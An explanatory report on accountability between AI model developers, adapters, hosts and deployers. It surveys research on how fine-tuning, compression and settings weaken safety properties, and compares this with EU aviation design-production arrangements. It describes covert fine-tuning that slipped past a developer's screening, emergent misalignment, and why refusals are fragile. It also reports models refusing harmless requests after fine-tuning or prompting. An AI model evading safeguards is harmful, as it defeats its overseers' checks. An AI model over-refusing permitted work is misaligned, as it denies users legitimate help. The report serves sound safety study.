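# Accountability links between AI model developers and the operators who fine-tune or deploy their models

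## Who builds, adapts, hosts and uses an AI model

An AI model often passes through several organisations before anyone relies on it. One company trains the model, a second trains it further for a particular job, a third hosts it on its own computers, and a fourth offers it to customers, patients or staff. Each can change the model's behaviour in ways that make it safer or more dangerous than the version its developer tested. An accountability link is a commitment between two of these organisations that keeps someone answerable for the model's safety after it changes hands. Companies in some other industries already put such commitments in writing. For example, the company that designs an aircraft part and the company that manufactures it sign a document dividing the work between them.

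An *arrangement* here is a signed document between two organisations that sets out who does what to keep a product's safety properties intact. A *safety property* is a stated, testable claim about a model's behaviour that bears on harm. For example, a maximum error rate on messages that describe an emergency is a safety property, but "safe for patients" is not, because nobody could test it as it stands.

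### The four roles

The *developer* trains a model and defines how it should behave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are developers. An *adapter* modifies a model that another organisation trained, usually by *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also includes modifications that don't change the weights, such as adding software that lets a model act in several steps. A *host* runs a model on its own computers and gives others access to it, free or for a fee, as Amazon and Microsoft do through their cloud services. A *deployer* uses the model in its own service or work. Adapters, hosts and deployers are all *operators*.

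One company can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs ChatGPT. Several adapters can also work on one model in sequence. Sources name these roles differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the adapter a "deployer" and the organisation that puts the model to use a "user", while the EU's AI Act calls the organisation using the model the deployer. The paper also identifies a "recipient", who is outside all four roles and experiences what the AI does without any part in producing it.

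Adapters exist largely because developers lack the capacity and sector knowledge to tailor a model to every use. Fine-tuning is also cheap, typically costing less than 1% of the original training in the research that Williams and colleagues review. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, that an adapter can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and without the developer knowing what the fine-tuning is for. Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

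In an invented example, developer A supplies a language model, adapter B fine-tunes it to answer messages from hospital patients, host C serves the fine-tuned model, and hospital D uses it. The model replies to questions about repeat prescriptions but must pass any message describing an emergency to a nurse. The four organisations agree on one safety property: at most 2% of emergency messages, or 20 in every 1,000, fail to reach a nurse.

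Any of the four could unintentionally break that limit. A could replace its model with a newer version that interprets symptoms differently. B could fine-tune on examples that contain few emergencies. C could change the software that runs the model, and D could reword the model's instructions on what counts as urgent.

### Three routes from developer to operator

How much A can do about any of this depends on how its model reached the others.

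On the first route, operators use the model through the developer's own interface. Their software sends text to the developer's servers and receives a reply, while the weights stay on those servers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, stress that this leaves the developer with a lot of control, since it typically reserves the right to change, withdraw or cancel the service at will. The developer can also monitor traffic for misuse, because every request passes through its machines, but it cannot see what happens after the reply. If A served D directly, A could read the message about chest pain and the model's reply, but it would not know whether a nurse opened the alert.

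Models on this route are routinely withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on May 8, 2026, the company gave customers about three months' notice that it would remove two chat models, and recommended a newer replacement. Operators can look up a model's shutdown date automatically, and OpenAI advises them to run representative requests through both models before they switch, which leaves the retesting to the operator. A 2% error rate measured on D's old model would not be evidence about the new one, so someone would have to repeat the measurement.

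The second route is fine-tuning on someone else's servers. The adapter uploads its examples, and the company that owns the servers trains and runs the model. If that company is the developer, it can inspect the examples and screen the finished model's inputs and outputs. These checks can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions without either check stopping them.

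The developer can also stop offering fine-tuning. A customer's forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a notice from OpenAI that it is winding down its fine-tuning platform and that existing customers can start no new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. A company that adapted a model this way does not control how long the model stays available, and may be unable to retrain it if a fault appears before then.

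When a cloud company owns the servers, the developer sees much less of how its model is used. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, the developer delivers its model and Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that only Amazon's staff operate, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's replies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may run automated checks for activity that breaches its own terms or the developer's, and in limited circumstances it may store or review inputs and outputs. Those checks look for customers who break the rules, so they are not designed to detect failures that breach no terms, such as a hospital's model missing emergencies.

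Developers can negotiate for more access to customers' data. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets Amazon keep customers' data and share it with the developer, and customers must turn it on to use certain models. The developer's inability to see this data on this route therefore results from contracts and product design, and a different agreement could change it.

The power to withdraw a model also shifts to the host, so the same base model can have a later end date with a host than with its developer. In February 2026, Microsoft told existing customers that they could continue fine-tuning two older OpenAI models on its platform (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). It had earlier promised to keep running customers' fine-tuned models past the retirement date.

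On the third route, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run or change them. Such a model has *open weights*. The developer has no connection to the copies and learns about them only from what operators choose to tell it. It can release a corrected version but cannot install it on anyone's computers. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, warn that these developers will "be unable to shut down or decommission" systems that others build with the weights, and that a developer whose weights leak ends up in the same position. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but it does not let the developer detect them.

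Williams and colleagues observe that an adapter who holds a model's weights may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one who works through an interface. In the example, B could examine and retest the whole model whenever it liked, and could keep using the base model even if A retired it. Open weights therefore shift control down the chain, to organisations that may have less money and skill to use it.

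### Why accountability thins out along the chain

Writers on AI use "accountability" in two senses, a distinction Cobbe and colleagues take from the scholar Mark Bovens. It can mean a virtue, being generally open and responsible, or a mechanism, a relationship in which one party must account for its conduct to another body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. The second sense is the useful one for safety properties. An organisation is accountable for a safety property when a law or document names it as the party that must explain and correct any failure and bear the consequences.

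The organisation that bears the consequences of a model's failure may be unable to explain or correct it. Suppose that in one month 5% of the emergency messages at hospital D never reach a nurse. D can discover this because it knows which patients turned out to be seriously ill, but it cannot explain the failure because it has never seen B's training examples or A's test results. B might be able to correct the failure, but only if someone reports it to B. A may know from its own testing that the model handles indirect descriptions of pain badly, but not know that a hospital is using it.

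An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but may be unable to find out about anyone beyond them. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the *accountability horizon*. If each organisation in the example has a contract only with its neighbour, D knows C and may know of B, but may never have heard of A. Even where the parties know one another, each has only part of the relevant information, because developers understand the model while deployers understand how it is used. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single party knows or controls enough of both the model and its use to assess the risks reliably. Reed and colleagues reach the same conclusion about regulated businesses such as banks, which have to manage risks that other companies built into their AI systems.

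They give three reasons why a user may not hear about such a risk. A supplier may know about it but not disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created the risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' contributions interact, and so appear only when the system is in use. A contractual duty to disclose can help in the first case but does little in the other two. If A's model and B's examples are each harmless but the combination misses emergencies, A and B have nothing to disclose until somebody tests the combination.

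Organisations can give a model conflicting instructions without knowing it. A system prompt is a standing text that an organisation places ahead of the user's message to steer the model. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in the chain can add one but can see only its own. B might use its prompt to tell the model to forward anything doubtful to a nurse, while D uses its own to tell the model to keep the nurses' workload down.

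Sorting out each party's contribution afterwards is no easier. Investigators can often take a faulty part out of a machine and trace it to its maker. Wang and colleagues argue that no one can split a fine-tuned model into the developer's share and the adapter's in this way, because fine-tuning changes the product itself. Anyone assigning responsibility then has to reconstruct what each party changed and what the change did. This is a good reason to settle the duties and start keeping records before anything goes wrong.

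Unequal bargaining power makes such an arrangement harder to get. A large developer or cloud company depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on it for a critical service. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI services typically come with standard-form contracts, at least for smaller customers, and with few checks on who the customer is or what it intends to do. These contracts also disclaim responsibility for what happens through use of the service. A hospital could probably get an arrangement from a specialist adapter like B, but is much less likely to get one from A.

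Barrett and colleagues propose that each organisation should take on the risk management tasks for which it has substantially better information or ability than the others, so that the division of work does not depend on bargaining. In the example, A would report the model's known weaknesses, B would test the fine-tuned version, and D would count the emergencies that were misdirected. The principle is sensible, but the guidance that contains it is voluntary, and organisations can apply it only if they know of one another.

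### How large the chain is

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart who supplies whom. They began with 36 large model developers and searched the web for each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations from the news articles, press releases and company blogs they found. The dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they filtered out those that rarely appeared. When they checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail. They could no longer check the sources for four others, and one had the wrong status.

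Some of the chains extend beyond the accountability horizon. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. IBM has rented OpenAI's models for clients whose applications needed a larger model than IBM's own. A person who uses one of those applications is three steps from OpenAI, which trained the model.

The map also shows that the best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the relationships. This concentration makes accountability arrangements look more feasible than the total of 9,700 organisations would suggest. A few developers and hosts could reach a large part of the industry by offering standard terms, but those few companies would then be the ones writing the terms.

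The real number of links is certainly larger than Cen and colleagues recorded, because they searched in English, found the most about the largest developers, and could not see private deals. About 80% of the relationships they recorded in a given month each appear in only one document, so a link can be missed if a single press release goes unpublished. Their map also connects organisations rather than model versions, so it might show that B buys from A, but not which version B fine-tuned or whether C is still running it.

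## How safety properties change after a model leaves its developer

Most research on how models change after they leave their developer measures one behaviour, refusal. Before release, developers usually give a chat model *safety training*, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Researchers then run a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions, and count how many harmful requests the model refuses.

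In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model can unintentionally weaken its safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, according to Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. On average, both fine-tuned models gave more harmful responses than the originals. A developer that screens customers' training examples for harmful content would have had no reason to reject these.

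### How much fine-tuning changes refusals

The size of the effect varies widely. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, measured it while demonstrating SafeTune, their software for repairing fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion weights on up to five kinds of ordinary data each, making one pass through the data for each of the 16 combinations. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of harmful requests refused, averaged over seven benchmarks.

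| Model | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but the subject of the training data did not reliably predict how far. Training on code barely changed Qwen's refusal rate, yet it cut the smaller Llama's from 78.1% to 13.6%. The smaller Llama's refusal rate fell more than the larger one's after training on law, but less after training on medicine. Seth and colleagues conclude that anyone who adapts a model should measure the safety of every version they deploy and not infer it from the subject alone. Their results strongly support this, although they trained each combination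 only once, so the small differences may be noise.

Fraser and colleagues estimated how large that noise can be by producing 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models. They repeated each training run five times with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained with the same recipe complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Adapter B in the hospital example would therefore need to test its model again after retraining it, even on exactly the same examples.

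The training method also affects how safe a model remains after fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 harmless examples. Training every weight raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 6.2% to 75.4%. Using *LoRA*, a method that needs less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, lowered the share to 2.4%. After 5,000 examples, however, the LoRA version answered 44.8% of harmful requests, compared with 71.2% for the fully trained version. On a Qwen model of similar size, LoRA held the figure to 9.1%.

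Safety can also recover as training continues. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmful replies generally increased during the first two passes and then declined. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning, while two were about the same and one was safer. Seth and colleagues tested after a single pass, so some of their models might have recovered with more training. But Fraser and colleagues, who also trained for five passes, saw harmfulness rise or stay high throughout, so an operator who fine-tunes a model cannot count on a recovery.

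Some of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter. The AI model they used as a judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Seth and colleagues found that the medical version of the larger Llama refused 79.5% of requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another. Two organisations could honestly report very different refusal rates for that model, so a safety property has to be defined by its test as well as its limit.

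### What happens to the models people publish

Researchers choose the models and data in such experiments. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing open-weight models. They compared each model with the safety-trained release in its family, using 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, mainly to see whether a repair patch would help.

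On a 100-point safety scale, the Llama group scored an average of 4.9 points below the release. That average includes the base model, which has had no instruction or safety training and scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the seven remaining models lost an average of about 3.1 points, though one, Vikhr-Instruct, gained 6.2. The four Qwen models showed no average loss, but their individual results ranged from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 18.5.

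The Qwen model that gained most on safety also became far more likely to refuse harmless requests, and its score on those requests fell by 29.7 points. Part of its safety gain may be a general reluctance to answer. At hospital D, such reluctance could cause the failure that the 2% limit is meant to prevent. If a patient writes about an overdose and the model declines to discuss it and doesn't alert a nurse, the response would count as a success on a refusal benchmark even though the hospital had missed an emergency.

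These losses are much smaller than most of those Seth and colleagues recorded, but the two studies used different models and scores, so their results are hard to compare. Han and Takahashi also favoured well-documented models and included some that their makers had designed to be unsafe. Even knowing what a model was designed to do helped little in predicting its loss, so a hospital that chose a model by its description could easily choose wrongly. One Llama model whose makers had set out to remove its refusals lost 1.9 points, while one fine-tuned for coding lost 3.1.

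### Medical and financial fine-tuning

Medical fine-tuning has no consistent effect on safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, compares two medical models with the Qwen models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and fell more, from 6.40 to 4.85, for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Nakao and Takemoto found more mixed results in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). They gave models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and counted how often each model violated medical ethics. Of 14 medical models, seven committed fewer violations than their general-purpose counterparts. The average improvement of 3.4 percentage points was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models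 were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart with 4 billion weights but safer with 27 billion.

Both of these tests mainly measure whether a model goes along with something harmful, but the hospital's model has to recognise urgency. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) come closer to testing this in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. They presented clinical cases in standard medical language and then again in words a patient might use, such as "throwing up blood". A medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B changed its assessment of urgency in 10 of the 34 cases it had first got right (29%), compared with 21% for the model before fine-tuning.

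The fine-tuned version was also easier to mislead. When a patient's account contradicted the laboratory results, it reversed a correct judgement in 50% of cases, up from 27% before fine-tuning. Its judgements changed with the patient's age, gender or place of residence in 13 of 40 paired cases, up from 6. A refusal benchmark would not have detected any of this damage. These counts are small and come from one fine-tuned model, so they show that such damage can occur but not how common it is.

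One possible cause is the training data. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports an AI model's safety ratings of the answers in HealthCareMagic-100k, a set of about 100,000 medical questions and answers. Only 27.68% received one of the two safest scores on a five-point scale. Adapter B could find nothing malicious in data like this, fine-tune on it, and end up with a model that gives overconfident diagnoses.

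A general benchmark can also miss damage in the area where a model will be used. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points. But on questions designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of replies that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The general benchmark had also failed to reveal the model's poor performance on these questions before fine-tuning.

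### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Fraser and colleagues describe a study, published in *Nature* in 2026, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on queries unrelated to code.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, tested a case closer to the hospital's. They fine-tuned two small models on bad medical advice, then gave them 520 harmful requests and scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5. When fine-tuning could change every weight, the Llama model's average rose from 1.11 to 3.65 and the Qwen model's from 1.24 to 3.86. Openly harmful training data raised the Qwen model's average only slightly more, to 3.98. Fine-tuning on summaries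 of everyday chats raised the scores much less, to 1.77 and 2.15.

Every test question in this experiment was a harmful request, so the experiment shows only a loss of refusals, which is narrower than the misbehaviour Betley and colleagues reported. The result still matters for adapter B. If B's examples contained enough dangerous advice, the damage could extend well beyond medicine, and a test of only patients' messages would not detect it. However, all the advice in the experiment was bad, while ordinary medical data mixes good answers with poor ones, so the result does not establish how much bad advice would cause this damage.

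Later researchers looked for the cause inside the model. According to Springer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal features that resemble *personas*, or characters, and linked the misbehaviour to a shift from one to another. On this view, training on bad advice strengthens a general bad-advice persona, which then appears in other subjects. Springer and colleagues object that the method needs a set of test questions to identify which personas are harmful, so it is more useful for diagnosing a problem than for predicting one.

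### Why refusals are fragile

One common explanation for why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals is that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on those before it. After safety training, a harmful request is very likely to get an opening such as "I'm sorry", which leads to a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning examples nearly all begin by answering the question, so training on them makes the model more likely to begin that way for every request, including harmful ones. Once a reply has begun to comply, it tends to continue.

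Guo and colleagues found good evidence for this. They made a fine-tuned Llama model begin its replies with a refusal phrase, without changing its weights. This reduced the share of harmful requests it answered from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version that had received extensive extra safety training before the fine-tuning, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version that had received less. They also copied the last layer's internal state, at the point where the model chooses its first word, from the model before fine-tuning into the model after it. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. The fine-tuned model apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction no longer controlled how it began its reply.

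The explanation does not predict how much damage a dataset will do. Solutions to mathematics problems also begin by answering, yet training on them lowered the scores of Seth and colleagues' models by at most 5.6 points. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, and the result was much less harmful than a model trained on the human-written answers. Both sets of answers are helpful, so unfamiliar content or style seems to matter as well. The explanation also covers only refusals, so it cannot account for a medical model that misjudges urgency.

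Other researchers attribute the loss of safety to particular training examples that pull the weights in a direction opposed to safety training. Guo and colleagues reduced this loss by training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training, but the model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples.

Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They treat a model's weights as the coordinates of a point in a space with billions of dimensions, so fine-tuning moves the point.

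1. Refusal depends heavily on a small number of directions in this space. Moving a short distance δ along them does damage of roughly λδ², where λ is the *curvature*, a measure of how sharply the model's behaviour changes in those directions. Movement in other directions does very little damage.
2. Training on an unrelated subject should begin by moving almost entirely in those other directions. If d of the n dimensions are sensitive, a random step has only about d/n of its squared length in them, which is tiny when n is in the billions.
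3. The path does not stay straight, because the best direction for learning the new subject changes as the weights change. If the path bends towards the sensitive directions, the distance moved along them grows as γt², where t is training time and γ is the strength of the bend.
4. Putting γt² in place of δ gives damage that grows as λγ²t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could explain why safety seems to hold at first and then collapses.

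The result applies only to early training, and only if the path bends in that way. Springer and colleagues found that calculating the bend took too much computation, so they tested a simpler overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. When training could change every weight, the score separated bad advice from most of the harmless data. It failed to flag one selection of ordinary instructions that raised the Llama model's harmfulness to 3.70, and it did not work reliably with LoRA. The score also can't be calculated until the adapter has finished training.

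The theory assumes that the original model is already as good as possible at each safety skill, so any movement along the sensitive directions counts as damage. It therefore cannot explain why some models, such as Vikhr-Instruct and UltraMedical, became safer. Two of Springer and colleagues' LoRA runs on harmless data did not increase harmfulness.

Another difficulty is that some of the sharpness the theory relies on may come from fine-tuning, whereas the theory treats it as a property of the original model. Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduced the curvature to roughly a hundredth of its earlier level across most of the model. The curvature rose again in the final layers only after fine-tuning, by a factor of 11 in the last layer. Other internal measurements are no better a substitute for testing. In Han and Takahashi's audit, the Qwen model that lost 13.5 points on safety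 had an internal direction for refusal almost identical to the original's.

### Changes without any training

A host can alter a model without training it. *Quantisation* compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so it needs less memory and runs on cheaper machines. Host C could compress B's model to save money, and B and hospital D might not know.

Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. These were all the files of up to 8 gigabytes, from 15 model families, that could write code. Seven of them (2.3%) barely worked, solving at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although less compressed versions of the same models did far better. All seven were among the 48 files that were heavily compressed versions of models with at most 4 billion weights,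 a failure rate of about one in seven for that group.

The broken model files still ran and produced text, so a host that checked only for this would not have noticed the problem. In response to a simple task, one produced a fluent introduction and the name and description of a function, but no working code.

Patodiya blamed defective conversion in an earlier version of the study but corrected this in the later one. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the developers' original weights, and the rebuilt weights matched the published ones exactly, so none of the five was corrupt. In most cases, the cause was the compression recipe, which omitted *calibration*, a step that uses sample text to decide where precision matters most. Adding calibration raised one Qwen model's score from 0 to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of its four failing compression levels. A smaller Qwen model still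 worked after compression with the same recipe without calibration. Verifying that a file is a faithful copy made by a known recipe therefore doesn't show that it works.

Genuine packaging faults also occur. A volunteer published two model files without a chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The software substituted a generic template, and the models solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the correct template, they solved 98 and 101.

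Patodiya tested coding ability. There is less evidence on how compression affects safety. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues (2024) suggesting that 2-bit models are easier to push into unsafe behaviour than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. Shen and colleagues report that a 4-bit Qwen model rarely changed its clinical judgements under pressure but picked up very little of the relevant information in a noisy case. They compared it with a different, larger model, so their result does not isolate the effect of compression.

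Settings can also affect a model's safety. Whoever runs the model can usually change its *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, a higher temperature made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

Even a well-meant instruction can make a model less useful. Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models in their study. Ethical violations fell only slightly, from 90.1% to 84.6% on average. But one of the 17, the smaller MedGemma, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. If hospital D added a similar sentence to its system prompt, its model might stop answering questions about repeat prescriptions, even though A, B and C had changed nothing.

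## Aviation's written arrangement between designer and producer

For many aircraft parts, one company designs the part and proves that the design is safe, and another makes it. In the European Union, both companies usually need an approval from an aviation authority, and they must agree in writing how they will make sure the finished part matches the design. The rules are in Part 21, an annex to the EU's regulation on aircraft certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes them with guidance on how to comply.

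### The duties in the rules

Under rule 21.A.133, a company that wants a production approval must hold or have applied for the approval of the design it will make, or have an "appropriate arrangement" with the company that does. A simpler route exists for some light aircraft. Without a production approval, a company can't issue release certificates on its own authority. A *release* is the signed decision that a product conforms to its approved specification and may be used. Customers rely on the certificate when they fit the part.

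The designer's duty is looser. Under rule 21.A.4 in *Certification of aircraft and related products, parts and appliances* (2013), the holder of a design approval must collaborate with the producer "as necessary" to coordinate design with production and to support the part once it is in service. *Eligibiliy 21.A.133*, a set of slides from the Swedish transport regulator Transportstyrelsen, notes that the rules for approving design organisations do not require an arrangement. A designer still has a good reason to sign one, because otherwise no other approved company can make its part.

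Rule 21.A.139 requires the producer to have a management system, under one accountable manager, which ensures that every part conforms to the design data and is safe to operate. The system must include procedures for tracing parts, controlling documents, handling nonconforming items and coordinating with the designer. Staff who don't do the work themselves must check whether it follows the procedures. A supplier without its own approval works under the producer's system, and a producer that pays an outside firm to audit its suppliers remains responsible for the result.

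Rule 21.A.165 requires the producer to establish that a part is complete, conforms and is safe to operate before it signs the release certificate. It also requires the producer to help the designer with any safety problems that appear later.

EASA's guidance, which is not legally binding, sets out what an arrangement should contain. A company may comply in another way if its authority agrees beforehand. The authority can inspect the producer and limit, suspend or revoke its approval, so a producer that ignores its arrangement risks losing the right to certify its own parts.

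### What the arrangement has to define

EASA's guidance lists nine matters that an arrangement must define. The UK has kept the same list since leaving the EU, in the Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC No 1 to 21.A.133(b) and (c) Eligibility*. One of the nine ties the arrangement to the producer's other legal duties, and the other eight are practical.

The designer must send the producer correct, up-to-date design data on time. *Design data* are the specifications a producer needs to make the product correctly. For an aircraft part, they include drawings, materials, dimensions, manufacturing processes, surface treatments and shipping conditions. EASA requires the data to be sufficient for the producer to repeatedly make parts that conform to the design. Timing matters because a producer that never receives a corrected drawing will keep making the part to the old design.

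The producer then develops its own manufacturing data, such as the program for a cutting machine. It could introduce an error at this step even if the drawing is right, so it needs a procedure to prove that it has transcribed the design correctly. It must also be able to trace which manufacturing data it used for each individual part.

The producer needs those records to help with problems in service. Suppose the designer learns that brackets made from one batch of metal are cracking. Only the producer knows which brackets came from that batch and where it sent them. If the problem is serious, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, an order that identifies the unsafe condition, the affected aircraft, the required action and the deadline. Without production records, the authority might have to ground or inspect every aircraft of that type.

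The producer must also help before the design has approval, for example by making prototypes and giving the designer access to test facilities.

Another item covers *deviations*, where a part differs from its drawing. If a worker drills a hole two millimetres out of place, the producer may not know whether this matters, because the designer calculated the loads around the hole. Under EASA's guidance, the holder of the design approval, or where necessary the agency, should have approved such differences. Permission to use a specific part despite a known deviation is called a concession.

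The arrangement must also establish *configuration control*, the procedures for tracking which version of the design each part follows. Without it, an inspector could compare a part with the wrong drawing.

The two companies must identify the people or offices who control all this. Transportstyrelsen suggests that producers keep a list of their contacts at each designer and check it during audits. This is sensible, because a contact may have left the company by the time a part fails.

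Finally, the designer must acknowledge that the data it supplies under the arrangement are approved. The producer cannot repeat the designer's stress calculations, so it relies on this statement when it signs.

EASA lets a producer receive the data through another producer instead of directly from the designer, as long as an effective link to the designer remains. This rule addresses the problem that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon, because the last company in the chain can't claim to know only its immediate supplier.

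### The one-page form

EASA also offers a sample form for companies that are separate legal entities. It divides the main commitments as follows.

| Commitment | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Send correct, up-to-date design data on time | Designer |
| State visibly which data are approved | Designer |
| Develop manufacturing data that comply with the design data | Producer |
| Help with safety problems in service | Producer |
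| Help to demonstrate compliance before certification | Producer |
| Deal with deviations and nonconforming parts | Both |
| Control the configuration of manufactured parts | Both |

When two companies share duties, each may leave the work to the other. The form reduces this risk by giving the producer the final decision on conformity. It also has a space for citing the procedures each company will follow, which may be in a contract, a quality plan or a handbook. Citing the procedures keeps the form short, but it also makes the form's effectiveness depend on how good they are.

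The rest of the form lists the parts covered, records the designer's acknowledgement that its data are approved, and has space for both sides to sign and date it. It also records whether the producer has *direct delivery authorisation*, the designer's permission to send parts straight to users such as airlines and maintenance companies. EASA requires this permission when the two companies are separate, so that someone keeps control of the parts' safety after delivery. In one of Transportstyrelsen's examples, a part maker without authorisation sends its certified parts to the aircraft manufacturer's own production organisation. An intermediary between designer and producer needs evidence that the designer has allowed it to pass the permission on.

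Designers and producers must document their arrangement even if they belong to the same company, because two departments can lose track of a change as easily as two companies can. Within one company, though, internal procedures that the authority accepts can replace the form. The requirement extends beyond large manufacturers. The CAA's *AMC1 21.A.122 Eligibility* requires a documented arrangement from companies that produce under a separate set of rules, without a full production approval. For some light aircraft, the CAA's *AMC-ELA No 2 to 21.A.133(c) Eligibility* accepts an arrangement as simple as a flow chart supported by self-explanatory forms.

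By the same reasoning, an AI company that trains a model, hosts it and uses it in its own chatbot should document how the teams responsible for each step tell one another about changes, because work still passes between teams within a single company.

### One part, from drawing to certificate

Suppose one company designs a bracket that holds an oxygen bottle in an aircraft cabin, and another company makes it.

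1. The designer completes the drawing, obtains approval and sends the drawing to the producer with a signed statement. According to the CAA's *AMC 21.A.4 Transferring of information on eligibility and approval status*, the statement must give the designer's name, the date, the part number, the aircraft or other products the data are approved for, the purpose of the data, any limitations and a reference to the approval.
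2. The producer turns the drawing into machine programs and inspection sheets, and checks them against the original.
3. It buys aluminium and confirms that the metal matches the specification. If the supplier or production line is new, it may inspect the first article in detail, destroying it if necessary.
4. It makes the bracket and records what it did. If a hole is out of place, it sets the bracket aside until the designer has approved the deviation or the producer has corrected it.
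5. An employee whom the producer has trained and authorised for this kind of part decides whether the bracket conforms and is safe to operate, then signs a release certificate called EASA Form 1. If the certificate is electronic, the system must tie the signature to that person and must not allow anyone to sign a blank form.
6. With direct delivery authorisation, the producer ships the bracket to a maintenance company, which can see from the certificate what the part is and who released it.

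The producer can also issue the same certificate for a prototype bracket whose design is not yet approved. In that case, the producer certifies only that the bracket matches the current design data, and nobody may install it on a certified aircraft in service. Once the design is approved, the producer can recertify the bracket as new if the data have not changed.

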